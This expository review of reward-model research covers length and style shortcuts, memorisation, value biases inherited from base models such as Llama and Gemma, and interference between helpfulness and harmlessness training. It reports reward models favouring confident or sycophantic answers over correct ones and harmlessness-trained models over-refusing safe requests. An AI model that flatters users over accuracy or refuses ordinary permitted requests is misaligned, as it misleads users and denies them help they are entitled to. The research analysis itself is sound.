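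Similar repairs have had mixed results elsewhere. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, collected votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. They used only votes for a response that was shorter than the other and had no more formatting. Five reward models scored the chosen response higher only 20 to 51% of the time. Some disagreement is expected, because selecting pairs in which the longer response lost will also pick up careless votes. Fine-tuning on pairs of responses in which one attribute had been altered raised agreement with the votes by 15 points for one model and lowered it by 2.5 for another. Liu and colleagues got larger gains by editing only the scoring head to make the score depend less on attributes such as length and confidence.

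These methods work from a list of suspected features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find such features automatically. The method generated explanations for 50 of a reward model's preferences, tested them on altered responses and found six likely shortcuts. Fine-tuning on data aimed at such shortcuts made three reward models more robust to them.

Removing one shortcut can also make another more important. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a reward model and a penalty for length. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published repair studies, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

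### What reward models memorise

A shortcut that works for most training pairs gets the others wrong, and a model may be able to fit those exceptions only by memorising them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, therefore looked for the kinds of pairs that reward models had to memorise. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares the probability a model gives to the human choice when the pair is in its training data with the probability it gives when the pair isn't:

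$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^{+} \succ y^{-}) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^{+} \succ y^{-}) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If models give a choice a 95% probability after training on it and 40% otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.55. If the probabilities are 95% and 90%, the score is only 0.05, because the models could mostly predict the choice from other pairs. Probabilities of 20% and 15% would also give a score of 0.05, so the researchers analysed the two probabilities separately as well.

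A single model can't supply both probabilities, so 25 models were trained on different subsets of the same data. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was held out of the other five. Each user's pairs were kept together, so a model's held-out pairs always came from people whose choices were not in its training data.

Verhoeven and colleagues did this for two datasets. In PRISM, users rated responses from 21 chatbots on a scale of 1 to 100, which yields 57,900 pairs. The English-language part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs of responses, all written by one chatbot. The researchers described each response by 84 features, including length, politeness and whether it complied with the request, and added what the datasets recorded about users and chatbots. They then trained a small neural network to predict the memorisation scores and estimated how much each feature contributed to its predictions.

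Much of the memorisation went to easy pairs. The more strongly a user preferred one response, the higher the probability the models gave that choice after training on it, but the probability for held-out pairs hardly changed. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise the close calls. If conflicts between principles are often close calls, they would be among the pairs that the models memorise too little.

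For PRISM, this result is partly due to the training loss, which included the strength of each user's preference. The same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss did not include it. However, the researchers had to estimate preference strength in Community Alignment from prompts that several users had answered, and only about 2% of conversations began with a supplied prompt.

In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which chatbot had written each response. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain chatbots. This shortcut was a reasonable guide to quality, since the users ranked the chatbots very similarly, but the models did badly on unseen pairs in which a usually preferred chatbot lost.

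In the Community Alignment dataset, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment meant to include more people with less education. The models' inputs did not include anyone's education level, so the models must have learned some pattern in these users' prompts and choices. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as memorisation of how the dataset was put together. But the users may have wanted different things from a chatbot, in which case the models had failed to learn a minority's preferences, and calling the pattern spurious would hide that failure.

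The models also relied too heavily on length and compliance when judging unseen pairs. They favoured longer responses and those that did what the user asked, and learned cases where people preferred a short response or a refusal only by memorising them. In some of the PRISM pairs with the highest memorisation scores, the chosen response was a single word.

The finding about refusals is the closest to a finding about principles. A model that has memorised particular refusals but scores compliance higher everywhere else would rank helpfulness above caution on new requests, even if it matched its annotators on the training data. However, some refusals are just unhelpful rather than cautious, and the study didn't separate these from conflicts between helpfulness and safety.

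The reward models were small, built from a Llama model with one billion parameters. The researchers trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after one, and the extra passes probably increased memorisation. They also ran a reduced version of the PRISM experiment on a model with three billion parameters. The larger model memorised slightly more, but scores for individual pairs correlated strongly between the two sizes, and the same groups of features mattered most. It is unknown whether this holds for much larger models. The analysis finds associations, so it can't prove that a feature caused the memorisation.

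### From style to values

Most of these experiments measure style, and a reward model that overvalues jargon may still put privacy above helpfulness whenever its annotators would. To show that a surface feature had changed how a model ranks principles, researchers would need to find a difference between the annotators' ranking and the model's, then show that the difference shrinks when the two responses in each conflict are alike in that feature. No published study appears to have done both. Buyl and colleagues compared the rankings but did not control for style. Revel and colleagues linked changes in tone to new disagreements with the labels but did not compare the rankings.

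Some studies come closer by setting style against a principle that researchers can check, such as accuracy. When Fein and colleagues put an expression of uncertainty before correct answers to factual questions, the accuracy of their five reward models fell by an average of 22.6%. When the user had suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24 to 63% of cases, even on questions where they otherwise scored the right answer highest. Confidence or agreement outweighed accuracy in these cases, but the tests compare the models' scores with the correct answers, not with the annotators' preferences. The annotators may have favoured confident and agreeable answers themselves, in which case the models reproduced their priorities accurately.

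In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four language models to compare chatbots' responses on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall verdict, without telling them which criterion mattered most. Across the chatbots, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. The safety figure is hard to interpret because most of the chatbots had almost the same safety score.

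The second experiment is better evidence. Rewriting one chatbot's responses in a sarcastic tone lowered its score by 96%, while changing one important fact in each response lowered it by only 13%. The first change affects a whole response and the second only a single claim, but few developers would want a false statement to lower a score so much less than a sarcastic tone does. But the judges were general-purpose language models following a prompt, so the experiment can't show what happens when a reward model learns from human labels.

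There is less evidence about harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that linguistic style can affect how consistently language models judge safety. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives a tentative example from a trained reward model. One of its comparison models was trained on data in which the chosen responses were longer and more hedged than the rejected ones. It still preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs. The harmful answers contained more hedging on average, and the model's margins correlated with the difference in hedging at 0.26, compared with 0.07 for the reward model it started from. The paper suggests hedging as a possible explanation but doesn't test it by removing the hedges.

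Planting a feature in the training data would give a cleaner test. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes adding a sycophantic opening to 80% of the chosen responses in Anthropic's data and 20% of the rejected ones. If the additions are independent, 64% of pairs have the opening only in the chosen response and 4% only in the rejected one. The best-fitting reward bonus for the opening is then ln(0.64/0.04), or 2.77 points, enough to outweigh most differences between principles. Researchers could train one reward model on the altered data and one on the original, add the opening to the helpful response in each test conflict, and compare how the two models rank the principles. This would show how much a known shortcut can change the ranking, but not whether naturally occurring shortcuts do.

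To find shortcuts that occur naturally in the data, researchers would need to compare chosen and rejected responses within each type of conflict between principles. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that chosen responses in HH-RLHF average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. With a gap that small, length is unlikely to explain most of the labels, but the average could hide larger gaps in opposite directions. For example, annotators might prefer long answers when they judge helpfulness and short refusals when they judge harm. The dataset is public, so researchers who have sorted its pairs by principle could also match them by length and check whether the reward model's ranking of principles moves closer to the annotators'.

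## Values carried over from the base model

A reward model starts training as a language model with a new scoring head. The language model has already learned from text which words, topics and kinds of answer go together. Preference labels adjust those associations but don't replace them. Two developers who train on identical labels can therefore end up with reward models that favour different values if they start from different base models.

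### How one label affects other responses

The base model converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, the hidden representation *h*. The scoring head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how a training step on one preference pair changes the score of a response outside the training data. If training adjusts only the scoring head, the change is approximately

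$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^{+}} - h_{x,y^{-}} \big\rangle$$

Here η is the step size, and *g* is one minus the probability the model already assigns to the annotator's choice. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point in the same direction. The new response's score rises if the base model represents it as more similar to the chosen response than to the rejected one.

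Suppose an annotator prefers the reply that withholds a schoolteacher's address, and the difference between the two replies' representations is (1, 0) in each of two base models. Another reply declines to give medical advice to a user who asks about chest pain. The first base model represents all refusals as similar and places this one at (0.8, 0.6). The second separates privacy from other reasons for refusing and places it at (0.1, 1.0). The annotator's label raises the medical refusal's score eight times as much in the first reward model as in the second. After many labels about addresses, the first reward model would also give higher scores to cautious medical replies, although no annotator had judged a medical question.

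Developers usually train the rest of the network too, which changes the representations, but Razin and colleagues got results that fit the formula even then. In one experiment, they taught reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. The reward models then ranked paraphrases of those responses perfectly. The labels contained none of the new wordings, so the base models must have supplied the link between the old wordings and the new ones.

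A reward model needs the associations it inherits from its base model to judge anything new. But where the labels give little guidance, as with conflicts that are rare in the data, those associations largely determine the scores.

### Scoring every token as an answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Scoring every token meant that the results weren't limited to responses the researchers had thought to include. All ten models did well on RewardBench. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 language models, which have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six on Meta's Llama 3 models, which have about 128,000.

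Two of the ten reward models came from one developer, who trained them on the same preference data but built one on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama model put "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to words for violence, along with slurs, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

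Some low scores probably came from the labels rather than the base model. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in the Llama model. The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data.

The rankings also depended on the wording of the question. "Best" and "greatest" gave similar results, but asking for the worst thing did not simply reverse the order. Answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well for both "best" and "worst". A word can therefore score well because it is a safe answer to almost any question, rather than because the reward model favours what the word stands for.

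Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Pleasant words are more common in English, so the researchers also controlled for emotional tone, after which the effect remained in two, five and eight models respectively. They suggest that the effect comes from the base models, which learn to give common words a higher probability. Annotators who liked plain language could produce a similar effect.

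### The comparison with EloEverything

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things taken from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The human data covered 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. People ranked "Universe" first and "Gravity" 7th, while the models ranked each about 320th on average. People ranked "Sex" about 70th, and the models ranked it 2,022nd.

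The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a reward model and the website's users averaged 0.29, compared with 0.55 between two reward models. Ignoring ties, a reward model and the users disagreed on the order of a little over a third of all pairs of items, and two reward models disagreed on a little under a quarter.

The researchers caution that these users are not a representative sample and have no incentive to answer truthfully. Unlike the reward models, the users also saw pictures and could ask for more context. Most importantly, the website's users are a different group from the annotators whose choices trained the models. The low rank of "Universe" may reflect a difference between the two groups or between the two tasks. Elle's *Reward Model Perspectives* used opinions on controversial topics instead and found reward models poorly aligned with several demographic groups, but that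 comparison doesn't involve the annotators either.

These ten models also weren't enough to determine how much the base model mattered. Base model, developer, size and RewardBench position each predicted which reward models would rank tokens alike. When Christian and colleagues put all four into one analysis, RewardBench position accounted for nearly all the explanatory power, though a further analysis still found a small contribution from the base model. The factors are hard to separate because three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and held positions 2, 3 and 5, while the Llama models had 3 to 8 billion and held positions 10 to 20.

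### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten models again in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a dictionary compiled by psychologists, which lists words for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

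When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma reward models did. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as they should if the scores reflect values. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

The highest-scoring tokens leaned towards communion in both the Llama and Gemma models, but less so in the Llama models. The Llama models' top ten tokens included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

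A second dictionary, of words for five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, and ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity lower. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. Llama models ranked authority words higher for both questions, which looks more like a bias towards the words themselves than a positive rating of authority.

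### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit this difference, their base models should show it too. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked the agency words higher and Gemma the communion words, with the same reversal for negative questions. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier versions, which had only been pretrained on large amounts of text, showed this pattern.

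The researchers then searched the whole shared vocabulary for the tokens that most distinguished the two models. In RLHF, the reward and the base model together determine what the finished chatbot writes. The calculation also works backwards: given any two language models, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities acts as the reward that would turn one into the other. The raw ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

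$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here *p* is Gemma's probability for a token and *q* is Llama's. If Gemma gives a token a 2% probability and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.63. If Gemma gives it one in a trillion and Llama one in a billion, the ratio is larger but the score is practically zero.

In the comparison of the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, above only a pair of asterisks used for formatting. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion. The gap generally grew with model size, so choosing a larger model from the same family would not obviously remove it.

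### Training on the same labels from different bases

A match between reward models and base models is only a correlation. To test whether the base model causes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using identical labels and settings. They saved a copy every 1,000 training steps and scored the vocabulary with each copy.

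When the two models were trained on the 77,000 pairs in the Skywork collection, the gap between them was widest at the first saved copy. It narrowed over the first four copies and stabilised about a third of the way through training, without closing. Training on the labels moved the models' scores closer together. The Gemma model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "decision".

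The researchers also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. The researchers estimate that mitigating this gap takes about 100,000 pairs or more, and conclude that enough preference data may overcome some inherited biases.

That amount was not enough for a third base model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its gap with the other two remained after training on about 100,000 pairs, and seemed to widen slightly on Skywork. A wider gap is compatible with inheritance, because the same labels can affect two models differently when their representations differ, as in the chest pain example.

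A large gap also remained between published Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers added a term to the loss that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences. Christian and colleagues' own method may have had a similar but milder effect, because they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Full training might move a model further from its base.

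These controlled runs provide two kinds of evidence that a comparison of published models cannot. First, the labels and settings were the same, so they can't explain the difference between the models. Second, the copies saved during training show when the difference arose. If the labels had created the gap between Llama and Gemma, it should have grown during training, but it was largest near the start. The runs can't identify which property of the base model matters, because the two base models differed in size, vocabulary, pretraining text and instruction tuning.

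The two reward models rank "freedom" and "love" differently, so at least one of them must also rank them differently from the annotators whose labels trained both. Nobody asked the annotators how they would rank the two words, so it is not known which model differs from them.

### From single words to whole responses

Reward models normally score paragraphs, in which a single word has little influence. In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues ran a small test of longer answers, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to find high-scoring strings. For one Gemma reward model, the algorithm again found answers built around "love". They presented this test as a proof of concept and did not repeat their main tests on longer text.

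Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *RewardBench 2*. They trained 120 reward models from many base models and tested them on complete responses in a new benchmark. On its 450 safety prompts, a reward model is right if it scores the one response that declines the request above the three that comply. The table shows the best result for each base model after training on the same two collections, which total about 350,000 pairs.

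| Base model | Accuracy on safety | Average over all six subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 82.7% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned to follow instructions | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretraining only | 83.1% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned to follow instructions | 79.8% | 73.3% |

The two instruction-tuned bases gave reward models of nearly equal overall quality, but the Qwen one was almost 10 points less accurate on safety, about four times the standard error expected from 450 prompts. The averages give no sign that it was a generally weaker model, which could have made it miss harmful requests. It may have given more weight to doing what the user asked, but these scores can't rule out a specific weakness in spotting harm.

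A reward model can be shaped by its base model's instruction tuning as well as by its pretraining. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on one small preference dataset and compared some of them with reward models trained from the corresponding pretrained versions. On the safety part of the original RewardBench, accuracy was 64.7% when they started from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and 84.6% when they started from the instruction-tuned version. Developers often use preference data in instruction tuning, so a reward model built on an instruction-tuned model may also inherit the priorities of an earlier group of annotators.

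The 20-point gap is much larger than the 7-point gap between the same two versions of Llama in the table. The benchmarks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit Christian and colleagues' finding that more preference data weakens the base model's influence.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. They had reward models rank eight chatbots' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, for example, ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the pattern held when the researchers separated the models by training data. This could be a preference for a familiar style as much as for particular values.

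### From words to an order of principles

A preference for certain words differs from a ranking of principles. "Freedom" and "love" don't conflict as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, but they can conflict when a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to look after a sick parent. One response might stress the user's right to choose, and another the bond with the parent. A Llama reward model might score the first one higher, but its choice might also depend on which response is more detailed or sympathetic. Mahajan and colleagues found that a chatbot's abstract ranking of values may not match its choices in dilemmas, which is a reason for caution in inferring a reward model's principles from the words it prefers.

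The closest evidence on conflicts between values also comes from chatbots. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used situations such as a friend asking about a cake that the speaker thinks deserves one star. The chatbot chose among phrases such as "amazing" and "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers inferred how much weight it gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind. They trained eight chatbots, one for each combination of two base models, two preference datasets (one was HH-RLHF) and two training methods. The base model appeared to affect the final weighting of these goals more than the dataset or the training method did.

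This result may overstate how much the base model influences a reward model. This kind of training usually penalises a chatbot for moving away from its starting point, which ordinary reward model training does not do. In half of the runs, the reward also came from an existing reward model, which limited how much the choice of dataset could matter.

Buyl and colleagues provide the best available check for principles themselves, because they trained reward models from two base models on the same labels. The two reward models' discrepancies with the annotators did not clearly differ in size on either dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the models ordered about 33 and 34 pairs of principles differently from the annotators. If these were mostly the same pairs, the base model made little difference to the order, and the cause probably lies in the labels or in noise that affected both models. If they were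 entirely different pairs, the two reward models would disagree with each other on about 67 pairs, about twice as many as either disagrees on with the annotators.

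## Limits of capacity and interference between objectives

A reward model has to fit every principle into one set of parameters and one score. When it ranks conflicting principles wrongly, the cause may be limited capacity, meaning that the network has too few parameters to represent the rule behind the labels. Two other limits can produce the same mistake. The form of the reward may be unable to express that rule at any network size, or the network may be able to represent the rule but training fails to find it.

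Suppose annotators put privacy above helpfulness when a user asks about a private person, and helpfulness above privacy when the user asks how to reach a public official. A larger network helps if the smaller one can't tell these requests apart, but not if the reward is a sum with one fixed weight for each principle, because fixed weights give both requests the same order. If training ended before the model had learned the rarer kind of request, longer training or more examples might be enough.

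### What a single score cannot express

Suppose a user asks where a named teacher lives. Reply X gives the street, Y the neighbourhood and Z only the town. An annotator who ignores small differences in privacy picks the more helpful reply, so X beats Y and Y beats Z. The difference in privacy between X and Z is too large to ignore, so the annotator picks Z. A reward model that gives each reply a single score cannot match all three choices, however large the model is, because scoring X above Y and Y above Z means scoring X above Z. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, notes that such cycles can arise systematically when different aspects of the same objects decide different comparisons.

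*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether any single score can match a set of choices exactly. The log odds of the choices must add up to zero around every loop of responses:

$$\ln\frac{p_{XY}}{1-p_{XY}} + \ln\frac{p_{YZ}}{1-p_{YZ}} + \ln\frac{p_{ZX}}{1-p_{ZX}} = 0$$

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score and treats the log-odds that people prefer X to Y as X's score minus Y's. The log-odds for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X must therefore add up to zero. If 70% of people prefer X to Y, 70% prefer Y to Z and 60% prefer Z to X, they add up to 2.10, so no set of scores can match all three percentages. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores predict that 57% of people prefer X to Z, although 60% prefer Z.

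The test can fail without a cycle. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, each 70% of the time. These choices rank the replies consistently, but scores that match the first two rates predict that X beats Z 84% of the time.

Some newer models avoid this limit by scoring pairs of responses. The General Preference Model turns each response into a vector and calculates from two vectors how strongly people prefer one response to the other. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains, swapping the responses only reverses the score's sign, so the preferences don't have to form a single order. In two dimensions, three responses spaced evenly around a circle can each beat the next. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports that this design captured cyclic preferences that are hard for Bradley-Terry models to represent. But the researchers constructed those cycles from UltraFeedback,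 so the result doesn't show how common cycles are in people's choices. HH-RLHF can't show this either, because it has only two responses to each conversation.

Fixed weights are a separate restriction. If a reward is a sum of helpfulness and privacy scores with fixed weights, two pairs of responses with the same differences in helpfulness and privacy get the same margin, whatever the user asked. An ordinary reward model takes the prompt as input and can in effect weight the principles differently for each request. The restriction still applies to Buyl and colleagues' rankings, which give each principle a single priority. A reward model that ranked privacy first for private people and last for officials might get a middling priority for privacy, which would describe neither case.

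### Training on one objective or on both

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for interference, meaning that a model performs worse on one objective because it learns another in the same parameters. They started from six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, and trained each on labels for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with three random seeds per combination, for a total of 54 reward models. The table gives each group's accuracy on held-out pairs of the kind it was trained on. The average for the specialised models is weighted 73 to 27, roughly the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF.

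| Base model | Parameters | Specialised models, weighted average | Mixed model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.14 billion | 70.4% | 64.4% | 6.0 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.36 billion | 72.6% | 68.5% | 4.1 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 74.3% | 73.2% | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 billion | 69.5% | 64.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.36 billion | 71.5% | 68.2% | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.77 billion | 69.9% | 64.7% | 5.2 |

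All the mixed models did worse than the specialised ones, although they were trained on more labels. The gap nearly closed as models grew in the SmolLM2 family, but not in the GPT-2 family, where GPT-2 large did worse than GPT-2 medium even when trained on helpfulness alone. A lack of parameters can't explain that result. A training failure is more likely, especially as the mixed version of GPT-2 large varied far more between random seeds than any other model.

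The researchers also ran the models on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks. The rows below show accuracy on five of them, averaged over the base models.

| Task | Better response | Harmlessness labels only | Helpfulness labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful requests | Refusal | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe requests with alarming words | Answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
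| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| AlpacaEval, hard | Stronger answer | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar, "neighbor" | Answer to the actual instruction, not a similar one | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

One specialised model had mostly learned to score refusals higher, and the other to score answers higher, whether or not the request was harmful. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training made models more robust to misleading responses, as in the last row. The AlpacaEval row suggests a simpler explanation: the harmlessness model tended to prefer the less helpful-looking response, which in LLMBar is often the right one.

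To measure what mixing loses, the researchers define behavioural retention. Let *C_H*, *C_S* and *C_HS* be the sets of pairs that the helpfulness, harmlessness and mixed models get right:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Retention averaged 0.57 on the 17 helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the eight harmlessness tasks. Helpfulness retention ranged from 0.96 on the hard AlpacaEval pairs to 0.24 on LLMBar's "neighbor" pairs. Harmlessness retention was highest for refusing offensive requests (0.87) and lowest on Do Not Answer (0.33), another set of requests that a chatbot should refuse. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves broad habits better than finer judgements.

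These figures are weaker evidence of interference than they look. If one specialised model nearly always prefers refusals and the other nearly always prefers answers, at least one of them is right about almost every pair, so retention is close to the mixed model's accuracy. Retention is 0.86 and accuracy is 86% on XSTest's harmful requests, and they are 0.33 and 31% on Do Not Answer. Three models that each guessed at random between two responses would have a retention of 0.5.

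The mixed model's task is also harder, because it must identify the kind of request, whereas a specialised model can simply favour refusals or favour answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chatbots, gives this as a reason for training two reward models. Some loss of accuracy would therefore be expected even if the objectives didn't compete for the same parameters.

### Shared neurons

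Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for such competition inside the networks. A neuron here is one unit in a network's feed-forward layers, and its activation is a number that varies with the text. They averaged each neuron's activation in the helpfulness model over the helpfulness data, and did the same with the harmlessness model and data. In each model, they counted the neurons with the top 10% of averages as specific to that objective.

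About half of all the neurons in the two sets were in both, compared with an overlap of 30% for random sets drawn from the same layers in the same proportions. The researchers then ablated groups of neurons in the mixed model by setting their activations to zero.

| Neurons removed from the mixed model | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
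| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

An overlap of one half means the shared group is twice as large as either of the others, but their effects differ by much more than a factor of two.

Ablation can show that neurons matter but not what they do, so the researchers used activation patching. They ran a specialised model, copied the activations of its shared neurons into the mixed model and recorded whether accuracy on a task rose or fell. They then did the same with the other specialised model. A task scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect.

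On harmlessness tasks, patching the shared neurons gave an average of −0.50, compared with 0.375 for random neurons. The two specialised models therefore tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks the averages barely differed, at −0.04 and 0.09. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives compete over the same neurons, and that this is a key reason mixed models do worse.

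The way the researchers selected neurons is a problem for this conclusion. Some neurons may be highly active on almost any text, and these would enter both sets without having anything to do with helpfulness or harm. This overlap is more likely because both specialised models start from the same base model, and the comparison with random neurons doesn't control for it. The researchers also tried selecting the neurons that had changed most since the base model. They preferred to select by activation size because removing the most active neurons had a larger effect, but removing very active neurons should do more damage whatever they represent.

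The ablation results look like general damage too. Removing the shared neurons moved accuracy closer to 50% on 16 of the 17 tasks with two responses. Accuracy fell from 87% to 62% on XSTest's harmful requests but rose from 22% to 36% on LLMBar's "neighbor" pairs. A model that has lost part of its signal drifts towards guessing, which moves its accuracy towards 50% from either direction. When the researchers removed harmlessness neurons from the specialised harmlessness model, it got better at recognising that safe requests deserve an answer, and its accuracy on XSTest's safe requests rose from 6% to 33%. They took this as a sign that the neurons had been suppressing helpfulness, but a drift towards guessing could also explain it, since 33% is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

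Patching provides better evidence, at least for harmlessness. On all eight harmlessness tasks, the score was zero or negative for shared neurons and zero or positive for random neurons. But the two specialised models give opposite verdicts on most of these pairs, so any neurons that carry the verdict would push in opposite directions in the two models. The result suggests that both models express their verdicts through some of the same neurons. It doesn't show that sharing them holds back the mixed model, which has learned its own way of using them. Researchers could test that by giving a mixed model extra neurons, or discouraging overlap during training, and checking whether the gap closes.

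Mixing two sets of labels can't explain the reordering of principles that Buyl and colleagues found on HH-RLHF either, because they trained their own reward models on the harmlessness labels alone. Principles may also compete within one set of labels, but Tanwar and Atanasova didn't test that in their experiments.

### Unequal amounts of data

The mixed models were trained on more helpfulness labels than harmlessness labels. Tanwar and Atanasova report a training set of 161,000, which matches the size of the full HH-RLHF dataset. Helpfulness pairs outnumber harmlessness pairs in that dataset by 2.8 to 1, according to the count in *CLHA* (2024).

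The mixed models lost more on refusals than on helpfulness, as this imbalance would predict. They averaged 50% across the 17 helpfulness tasks, one point below the models trained on helpfulness alone. On the six tasks where the right response is a refusal, they averaged 61%, against 92% for the models trained on harmlessness. Part of that second gap must arise because the harmlessness models favor refusals on all tasks. Training a mixed model on equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness examples would help separate these explanations, but Tanwar and Atanasova report no such run.

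Bai and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in 2022. They held the training set at 42,000 comparisons, varied the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and repeated this for seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy depended less on the mixture as model size increased.

They also tried keeping all the data and multiplying the loss on harmlessness pairs by a factor λ:

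$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Their data had at least twice as many helpfulness comparisons, so raising λ from 1 to 10 shifted most of the weight from helpfulness to harmlessness. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. Tanwar and Atanasova's models are near the small end of this range, where the weighting matters most.

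### Whether larger models escape the conflict

Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models cope better because they are more able to separate reasonable requests from harmful ones. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which they recorded a model's activations on helpfulness prompts and measured how unusual the activations on other prompts were by comparison. The method worked better in larger models. In the best case, it scored a harmful prompt as more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time, without having been given any harmful examples.

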